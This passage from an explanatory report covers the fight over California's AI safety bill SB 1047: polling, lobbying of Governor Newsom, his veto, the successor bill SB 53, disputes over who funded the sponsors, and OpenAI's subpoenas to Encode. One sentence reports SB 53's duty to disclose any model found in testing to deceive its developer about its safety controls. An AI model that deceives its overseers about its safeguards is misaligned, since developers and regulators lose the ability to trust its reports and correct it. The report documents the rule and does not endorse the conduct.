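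The joint poll is the best evidence that Californians favoured SB 1047. In its later questions, after respondents were given a fuller set of arguments, 54 percent sided with the supporters and 28 percent with the opponents. When people also saw who was on each side, with Pelosi and Mayor Breed among the opponents, support fell to 48 percent and opposition rose to 33 percent. That is still a clear lead, but far below the 77 percent that the sponsors were still quoting on the day of the veto. None of the four polls measured how many voters would have held a veto against Newsom, which matters more to a governor than whether voters agree with a summary of a bill.

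### Pressure on Newsom

Opponents sought out lobbyists who knew Newsom. Andreessen Horowitz, the venture capital firm that led the campaign against the bill, hired Jason Kinney, whose birthday dinner Newsom had attended in breach of the state's COVID rules. The American Prospect reported that Y Combinator, a start-up incubator, hired its first California lobbyist, who also had close ties to the governor.

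Lofgren wrote to Newsom and the Assembly's speaker, and personally urged other legislators to reject the bill, according to *Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort*, a news report on the veto. The investor Ron Conway, who had previously supported both Newsom and Wiener, also fought the bill. The Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* reported that Conway was one of more than half a dozen tech executives and investors who each gave over $100,000 to Newsom's campaign against the recall.

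Newsom voiced his doubts about the bill at a Salesforce conference in mid-September. He said he wanted California to keep its dominance in AI and worried about a "chilling effect" on open-source developers. "I can't solve for everything," he said. Backstage, he had listened to two leaders in the field argue for and against signing. He told the Los Angeles Times that with a bill like this, the decision "depends on who the last person on the call was". By the day before the veto, prediction markets put the bill's chances at 33 percent.

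### The veto and its reasons

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. He objected that the bill covered only the largest models, which could give the public a "false sense of security" while smaller, specialised models proved just as dangerous. He also objected that it would impose strict standards on "even the most basic functions" of a large system, even if nobody used it in a risky setting. His veto message, which the blogger Zvi reproduced in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe but called for rules based on "an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI. Newsom announced a working group to help design them. Its leaders included Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist and start-up founder who had opposed the bill.

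Wiener complained that Newsom had said the bill "doesn't go far enough, yet goes too far". The two objections are consistent if Newsom believed that the law should regulate risky uses of AI rather than the models themselves, which is how one of Astral Codex Ten's sources read him. The blog's author replied that this makes little sense for the dangers the bill addressed, because a terrorist who adapts a model for an attack won't obey rules about its use. Either way, Newsom rejected the bill's basic approach, and none of the August amendments could have met that objection. In the sponsors' joint release, Wiener said he would have welcomed the governor's input while there was still time to change the text.

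The sponsors blamed the tech industry for the bill's defeat. Olle said it showed the "enduring power and influence of the deep pocketed tech industry". Calvin said, more mildly, that supporters were up against an industry that wasn't used to substantive regulation and had put a lot of energy into avoiding it. Before the veto, in an interview excerpted in *Nathan Calvin on California's AI bill SB 1047*, he had also suggested that some opponents fought a modest bill so hard because they saw it as a first step towards shutting down AI development. Gandhi later told the makers of a documentary for The Inside View that tech lobbying in Washington had succeeded by getting the government "to do absolutely nothing". None of the three named a mistake of their own in these accounts.

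Other supporters went further, saying that Newsom had vetoed the bill to serve donors or a future presidential campaign. Transformer's *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires* presented this as fact, and TIME's *Governor Newsom's Veto on the AI Bill Was a Mistake* told readers to "follow the money". Catie Stewart, a consultant who used to work for Wiener, made the same argument more carefully, saying that angering tech donors is a frightening prospect for anyone who may run for president.

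The donations, friendships and hired lobbyists are documented, but the claim that they decided the matter is an inference, and nobody has produced a conversation or message that shows it. A simpler explanation also fits the record. Newsom had long argued that California should not over-regulate its most important industry, and he had made a similar case when he vetoed limits on driverless trucks. The state budget depends heavily on taxes from wealthy tech workers and investors. He sometimes went against the industry, and that year he signed a bill against "addictive feeds" for children that its trade groups opposed. His spokesman said he rejected the "friend-or-enemy framing" of his relations with tech. The lobbying most likely pushed him in a direction he already favoured, and his remark about the last person on the call suggests that access had some influence.

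### SB 53

Wiener also wrote SB 53, which was based on the report by Newsom's working group and required the largest AI developers to publish their safety plans and follow them. Encode and Economic Security California Action sponsored it, as they had SB 1047, and the Secure AI Project replaced the CAIS Action Fund as the third sponsor. Olle's organisation sponsored the bill although she had said a year earlier that she was sceptical the working group would produce "anything meaningful". Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047.

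In SB 53, the sponsors gave up the most contested part of SB 1047, the ban on releasing unreasonably risky models, and with it the attorney general's power to sue over harm that followed. Senator Scott Wiener's office stressed in *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Awaits Newsom's Decision* that SB 53 created no new liability for harms that AI systems cause. The attorney general could seek penalties only for breaches of the act. The office's summary doesn't mention a shutdown requirement or yearly outside audits.

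SB 53 kept much of the rest of SB 1047. Developers still had to write safety plans, and now they had to publish them. They also had to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. The bill again protected employees who exposed serious risks from retaliation, and it restored CalCompute. It added a duty to report any model found during testing to be deceiving its developer about how well its safety controls worked, if the deception materially raised the risk of catastrophe. The sponsors were still concerned with extreme risks, but they had settled for making companies disclose them.

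SB 53 was close to what Ball had proposed after the veto, which was to break SB 1047 into pieces such as transparency rules and whistleblower protections. Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten had doubted that a weaker bill would win anyone over, but Newsom signed SB 53.

In 2024 the campaign had asked Newsom to trust eminent scientists and to add AI to his list of achievements. In 2025 Encode instead presented SB 53 to him as his own idea. Its letter of September 24 (Encode, 2025) matched each of the recommendations from Newsom's working group on safety plans, testing, incident reports and whistleblowers to a part of the bill. The group's report had not endorsed any particular bill, but Newsom would have found it awkward to veto rules that his own experts had more or less outlined.

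Encode's 22 co-signers were mostly groups concerned with children, parents, young people and online harms, such as Common Sense Media and Mothers Against Media Addiction. They opened their letter with the damage social media had done to a generation and argued that lawmakers should not repeat that mistake with AI. NOW, Fund Her and ParentsTogether Action had used the same comparison in 2024, when it was one argument among many. The co-signers were roughly the broad alliance Ball had feared, but they were lobbying for a narrower bill than the one he had opposed.

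Economic Security California Action changed its message least. In August 2025, it announced the progress of its AI legislation under a headline about bills to "Democratize AI Access", much as it had introduced SB 1047 eighteen months earlier with a headline about a public cloud.

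## June 2024 to 2026: the dispute over who funded the sponsors

The sponsors blamed the tech industry's money and power for the veto. Since the summer of 2024, their opponents had complained that a few rich people who fear human extinction had paid for the bill. In 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed a full list of Encode's donors. The opponents' complaint has a solid basis for the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a weaker one for Encode and almost none for Economic Security California Action.

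### What the groups have to disclose

The CAIS Action Fund and Economic Security Project Action are both 501(c)(4)s. Congress.wiki's *Encode AI Corporation* describes the body Encode uses to lobby in Washington as a 501(c)(4) too. A 501(c)(4) must file a yearly tax return that shows its income, its spending and what it pays its officers. It doesn't have to disclose its donors to the public, and since 2020 it hasn't had to name them to the tax authorities either. Charities can also keep donors' names out of the public copy of their returns. But foundations must list the grants they make, so most of what outsiders know about who funded the sponsors comes from the funders' own disclosures.

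The returns also arrive late. InfluenceWatch's *Center for AI Safety (CAIS)*, a profile by a conservative research group, noted that the Action Fund had not filed one by June 2024. The tax authorities received the fund's first return on November 15, 2024, according to the nonprofit database Cause IQ. That was nearly seven weeks after the veto, so outsiders could not have looked up even the group's total income while the bill was pending.

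### CAIS and its lobbying arm

Open Philanthropy recommended four grants to CAIS, the charity, before Wiener introduced SB 1047. Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety* (2022) describes the first. The other three appear on the site of Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety* (2023) describes the first of those three.

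| Date | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | $5,160,000 | General support |
| February 2023 | $1,433,000 | Fellowship for philosophers, a workshop and competition prizes |
| April 2023 | $4,025,729 | General support |
| October 2023 | $1,866,559 | "Exit grant" for about a year of operating costs |

The four grants total about $12.5 million. Ball wrote that CAIS had received "nearly $10m" by the time Wiener turned to it. That slightly understates the amount, which was $10.6 million in September 2023, when Wiener published his outline. Ball may have counted only the two large grants for general support, which come to $9.2 million.

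None of the four grants mentions California or legislation, but a charity can spend general support on whatever it likes, including some lobbying. The timing of the last grant is better evidence for the sponsors. Good Ventures called it an exit grant. Open Philanthropy was ending its support for CAIS a month after Wiener's outline and four months before the bill, when a funder that wanted to buy a bill would hardly have left. Still, a year of operating costs would have lasted until about October 2024, so the grant probably helped to keep CAIS running through the whole campaign.

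CAIS depended heavily on this one source at first. The November 2022 grant equaled more than three quarters of the $6.7 million in revenue that CAIS reported for that year, according to Cause IQ. By 2024 revenue had grown to $10.2 million, and no single funder supplied half of it. Longterm Wiki's *Center for AI Safety* takes the 2024 revenue figure from the charity's tax return. Impala's *Center for AI Safety Inc*, an automated summary, lists the Silicon Valley Community Foundation and the National Philanthropic Trust among the main funders that year. Both manage accounts for individual donors, so the list doesn't show who chose to give. Longterm Wiki's *Grant to Center for AI Safety* adds $1 million in 2024 from Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who has long funded work on extinction risks, but the site marks that entry as needing attention.

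The Action Fund's donors are unknown. It took in $718,870 in 2023 and $3,577,153 in 2024, the year of SB 1047. Its spending rose from about $139,000 to $2.4 million, according to the nonprofit database Siviq. Some of that spending was for work in Washington. The Open Philanthropy grants went to CAIS, the charity. Critics usually treated CAIS and the Action Fund as one organisation, but they did not trace any of the grant money to the Action Fund.

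### The other two sponsors' money

Encode's *Donate* page lists seven institutional funders: America's Promise Alliance, the Archewell Foundation, the Future of Life Institute, the Heising-Simons Foundation, the Responsible Technology Youth Power Fund, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the We Are Family Foundation. InfluenceWatch's *Encode Justice* also lists the Omidyar Network and the Princeton Prize in Race Relations. Encode refuses money from corporations, foreign governments and executives at frontier AI companies. It accepts gifts from ordinary employees of frontier AI companies and says it has received gifts from employees at every one of those companies.

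Of these funders, only the Future of Life Institute and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mainly distributes Tallinn's money, are closely tied to worries about extinction. Encode's list gives no amounts or years. The only grant of known size is $250,000 for general support, which the institute published in February 2025 (Future of Life Institute's *Encode* (2025)). Unless the money arrived well before that date, it came too late for SB 1047, though it could have paid for work on SB 53.

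The available figures for the third sponsor cover the whole national group. ProPublica's *Economic Security Project Action Inc* shows revenue of $2.5 million in 2023 and $4.6 million in 2024, almost all of it from contributions, and lists no donors. The group had taken in nearly as much in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so the increase alone does not suggest AI money. The group's chair is Chris Hughes, who co-founded Facebook with Moskovitz and others.

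According to the returns, the lobbying arm paid 40 percent of Olle's salary in 2023 and 60 percent in 2024, and a related organisation paid the rest. The lobbying arm's share had been higher still in 2021. If the split reflects her hours, she spent a larger share of them on advocacy in 2024, the year of SB 1047, than in 2023.

### Did effective altruists buy the bill?

In Ball's version of this charge, donors funded the experts who supplied the bill, and no one had to be bribed. He argued that when ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, nearly all the groups working on AI policy drew their staff and money from effective altruism, and that legislators who knew little about AI listened to them because "they were the only ones who showed up". Senate leaders then held a series of forums with more than 150 people from universities, companies, unions and civil rights groups, and Ball thought this had calmed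 Congress. Sacramento held no similar forums.

Other critics were blunter. *The Endgame of California's Anti-AI Bill*, a post on Brian Chau's blog From the New World, said that "Doomer billionaires" were paying the salaries at CAIS and that the bill "serves only AI Doom's billionaire donors". A later post on the blog named Moskovitz, Tallinn and Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the failed crypto exchange FTX, as backers of a movement with hundreds of millions of dollars. When Garry Tan, who runs Y Combinator, saw a list of the bill's supporters that included groups Tallinn had funded, he wrote, "EA just doing EA things," Goldman reported.

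These critics had no better claim to be disinterested than the people they criticised, though their interests don't make them wrong about CAIS. Y Combinator invests in AI start-ups and lobbied against the bill. Chau ran Alliance for the Future, a group that opposes AI regulation. Ball was a fellow at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute. Mike Solana, the founder of Pirate Wires, is an executive at the venture capital firm Founders Fund.

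Astral Codex Ten hardly disputed the connection. It joked about "our conspiracy" and counted CAIS as part of its own side. It answered that the opponents had far more political influence because they had spent decades building it through donations and favours, while the AI safety movement was too new to have done so. This is a fair account of why Newsom might have listened to the opponents, but it doesn't answer Ball's point about who was present when Wiener's staff needed technical advice.

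Ball is largely right about that. Without Open Philanthropy's money, CAIS would have been much smaller in 2023, if it had existed at all, and Wiener would have had fewer experts to call. But the money explains less about the bill than he suggested. Wiener had become interested in the subject and published his outline before the sponsors helped with the text. The shutdown requirement and the clauses on models that act on their own reflect a fear of losing control of AI, but the bill's definition of critical harm started at $500 million in damage, far short of extinction.

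The charge fits CalCompute worst, because donors who wanted only to slow AI down had no reason to want a public cluster that would let more people train models. Economic Security California Action wanted the cluster for its own reasons, and Astral Codex Ten described the group as a "generic progressive nonprofit" outside the movement. The group's donor list might show some overlap, but nothing in its history or its message about SB 1047 suggests that effective altruists directed it.

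A grant does not reliably show a group's position on this bill. Longterm Wiki lists $189,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2023 for the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that Ball later joined.

### Hendrycks and Gray Swan

Ball also accused Dan Hendrycks, the head of CAIS, of a conflict of interest. He wrote that Hendrycks, while drafting SB 1047, had co-founded a company that might sell compliance services if the bill passed. The company was Gray Swan, which tests the security of AI models. The concern was reasonable, because every developer the bill covered would have needed people to do the safety testing and yearly outside audits it required. Ball added that people who write a regulation are often well placed to get jobs enforcing it.

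By the time Ball's article appeared in August 2024, Hendrycks had said he would give up his stake in Gray Swan, following a Pirate Wires report on the company. Astral Codex Ten, writing after the veto, treated the divestment as complete. Neither article gives the size of the stake or the dates he acquired it and gave it up. Astral Codex Ten first wrote that he had given away about $20 million in equity, then corrected this in a footnote. The Gray Swan shares were worth far less, and the $20 million was equity in Musk's xAI, which Hendrycks says he turned down.

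So Hendrycks stood to gain during at least part of the Legislature's work on the bill, and he gave up the stake only after the press noticed it. The stake seems unlikely to have been his motive. He had been warning publicly about extinction since at least 2023, and if his account of the xAI offer is right, he refused far more money than Gray Swan could have brought him. But a conflict of interest doesn't depend on motive, and he would have been in a stronger position if he had sold before anyone asked.

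### Did the bill serve large AI companies?

Some opponents suspected the reverse of Ball's story, that the bill would help the largest AI companies by burdening their smaller rivals with rules. Economists call this regulatory capture. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had raised this suspicion in May 2023 by asking Congress to regulate AI. Opponents told Goldman that SB 1047 could concentrate power in a few rich companies and hold back start-ups and open-source developers.

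OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed the bill, and Astral Codex Ten said this proved the suspicion "exactly wrong". Even Anthropic had been reluctant. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June 2024 that such regulation was premature and that the industry should first agree on its own safety policies.

The companies' opposition is strong evidence but not quite proof, because a law can cost a large company money and still hurt its competitors more. The $100 million threshold, which exempted nearly every start-up, is a better answer. Yacine Jernite, a researcher at the open-source AI company Hugging Face, raised the harder case of public bodies, charities and coalitions of researchers, which may also train models large enough to fall under the bill. They would have had the same duties as Google, probably with fewer lawyers to help meet them.

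The donors' investments make the charge stronger than most critics made it. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, and Moskovitz took part. Musk, who endorsed the bill, owned xAI. Some of the bill's most prominent backers therefore had money in companies that compete with OpenAI. But the law would have applied to those companies too, and Anthropic had pressed Wiener to weaken it. It is unclear what advantage SB 1047 would have given these investors.

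### OpenAI's subpoenas to Encode

OpenAI raised the question of funding again in 2025, during Musk's lawsuit to stop it from changing from a nonprofit-controlled organisation into a for-profit one. Encode had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments. In August, while the Legislature was still considering SB 53, OpenAI served one subpoena on Encode and another on Nathan Calvin personally (Krietzberg, 2025, *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield*). Calvin had left the CAIS Action Fund for Encode and was now its general counsel. A sheriff's deputy brought the subpoena to his home as he and his wife were sitting down to dinner.

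Calvin kept fairly quiet until Newsom had signed that bill, then published his account on October 10. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied by posting the nine requests for documents, which Zvi, in *OpenAI #15*, reproduced. They covered:

- any part Musk had played in founding Encode, and any money from him;
- any coordination with Musk, Meta, Mark Zuckerberg or the Future of Life Institute in Encode's lobbying and public statements about OpenAI;
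- the identity of every Encode funder, with amounts and dates;
- OpenAI's own governance and restructuring, an open letter about it, and bids to buy the company;
- "All Documents and Communications concerning SB 53 or its potential impact on OpenAI".

The request on SB 53 was broad enough to include any message to a lawmaker or aide, though the requests do not mention legislators. Calvin said OpenAI was asking for his private texts and emails with California legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. He accused the company of using the Musk case as a pretext to intimidate people working on a bill to regulate it.

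Kwon called the subpoena a routine step. He said a safety group siding with Musk without having fully disclosed its funding "raises legitimate questions about what is going on". He denied that OpenAI had opposed SB 53, and said lawyers normally ask for "all" documents and then negotiate a narrower list. Ann O'Leary, a lawyer for OpenAI, said the company wanted to know whether the groups' backers "hold direct equity stakes in competitors" worth billions of dollars, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*.

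O'Leary's question was fair, and Encode's website gives part of the answer. It lists the Survival and Flourishing Fund as a funder, and the fund's main donor is an investor in Anthropic. Calvin said that Musk didn't fund Encode and that the two had never spoken, and OpenAI has produced nothing to contradict him. The closest known link is indirect, through the Future of Life Institute, which received $10 million from Musk in 2015 and gave Encode its grant a decade later.

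Kwon's defence is weakest on SB 53. A request about Musk's role in the bill would have served the lawsuit, but OpenAI asked for everything Encode had on the bill. Kwon also said the company had been asking for some time who was paying for Encode's work on SB 53, which suggests that its interest went beyond Musk. His claim that OpenAI did not oppose the bill fits poorly with its letter to Newsom. *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law* (Goldman, 2025) reports that the letter asked the state to treat companies as compliant if they had signed certain federal or international safety agreements.

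Michael Page, a former litigator who had worked at OpenAI and later with several of its critics, disputed that the subpoena was routine. He pointed out that Encode was not a party to the case and that its brief had already given information about its funding. Timothy Lee, a journalist who has covered such cases for 20 years, said he had never heard of a company behaving this way. He thought OpenAI might have hired aggressive lawyers and failed to supervise them. Joshua Achiam, who led OpenAI's mission alignment team, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great".

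NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025) reported that at least seven nonprofits, including Encode, received subpoenas. Several of the others had filed nothing in the Musk case. Field's *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (2025) reported that one of them, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, had to answer a request for its documents on SB 1047. In August a judge in the case said the court was reconsidering the line of inquiry it had allowed OpenAI because of how much the company was trying to obtain through it.

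Encode never handed over a list of donors. Its lawyers, who worked for free, told OpenAI that Encode had no Musk funding to document and objected to producing Calvin's private messages. Calvin said OpenAI did not reply. Kwon said Encode's side had denied having some of the material and refused to provide the rest. "Discovery is now closed, and that's that," he wrote. No known disclosure in 2026 added to what the groups and their funders had already published, and the people who gave the CAIS Action Fund $3.6 million in 2024 remain unnamed.
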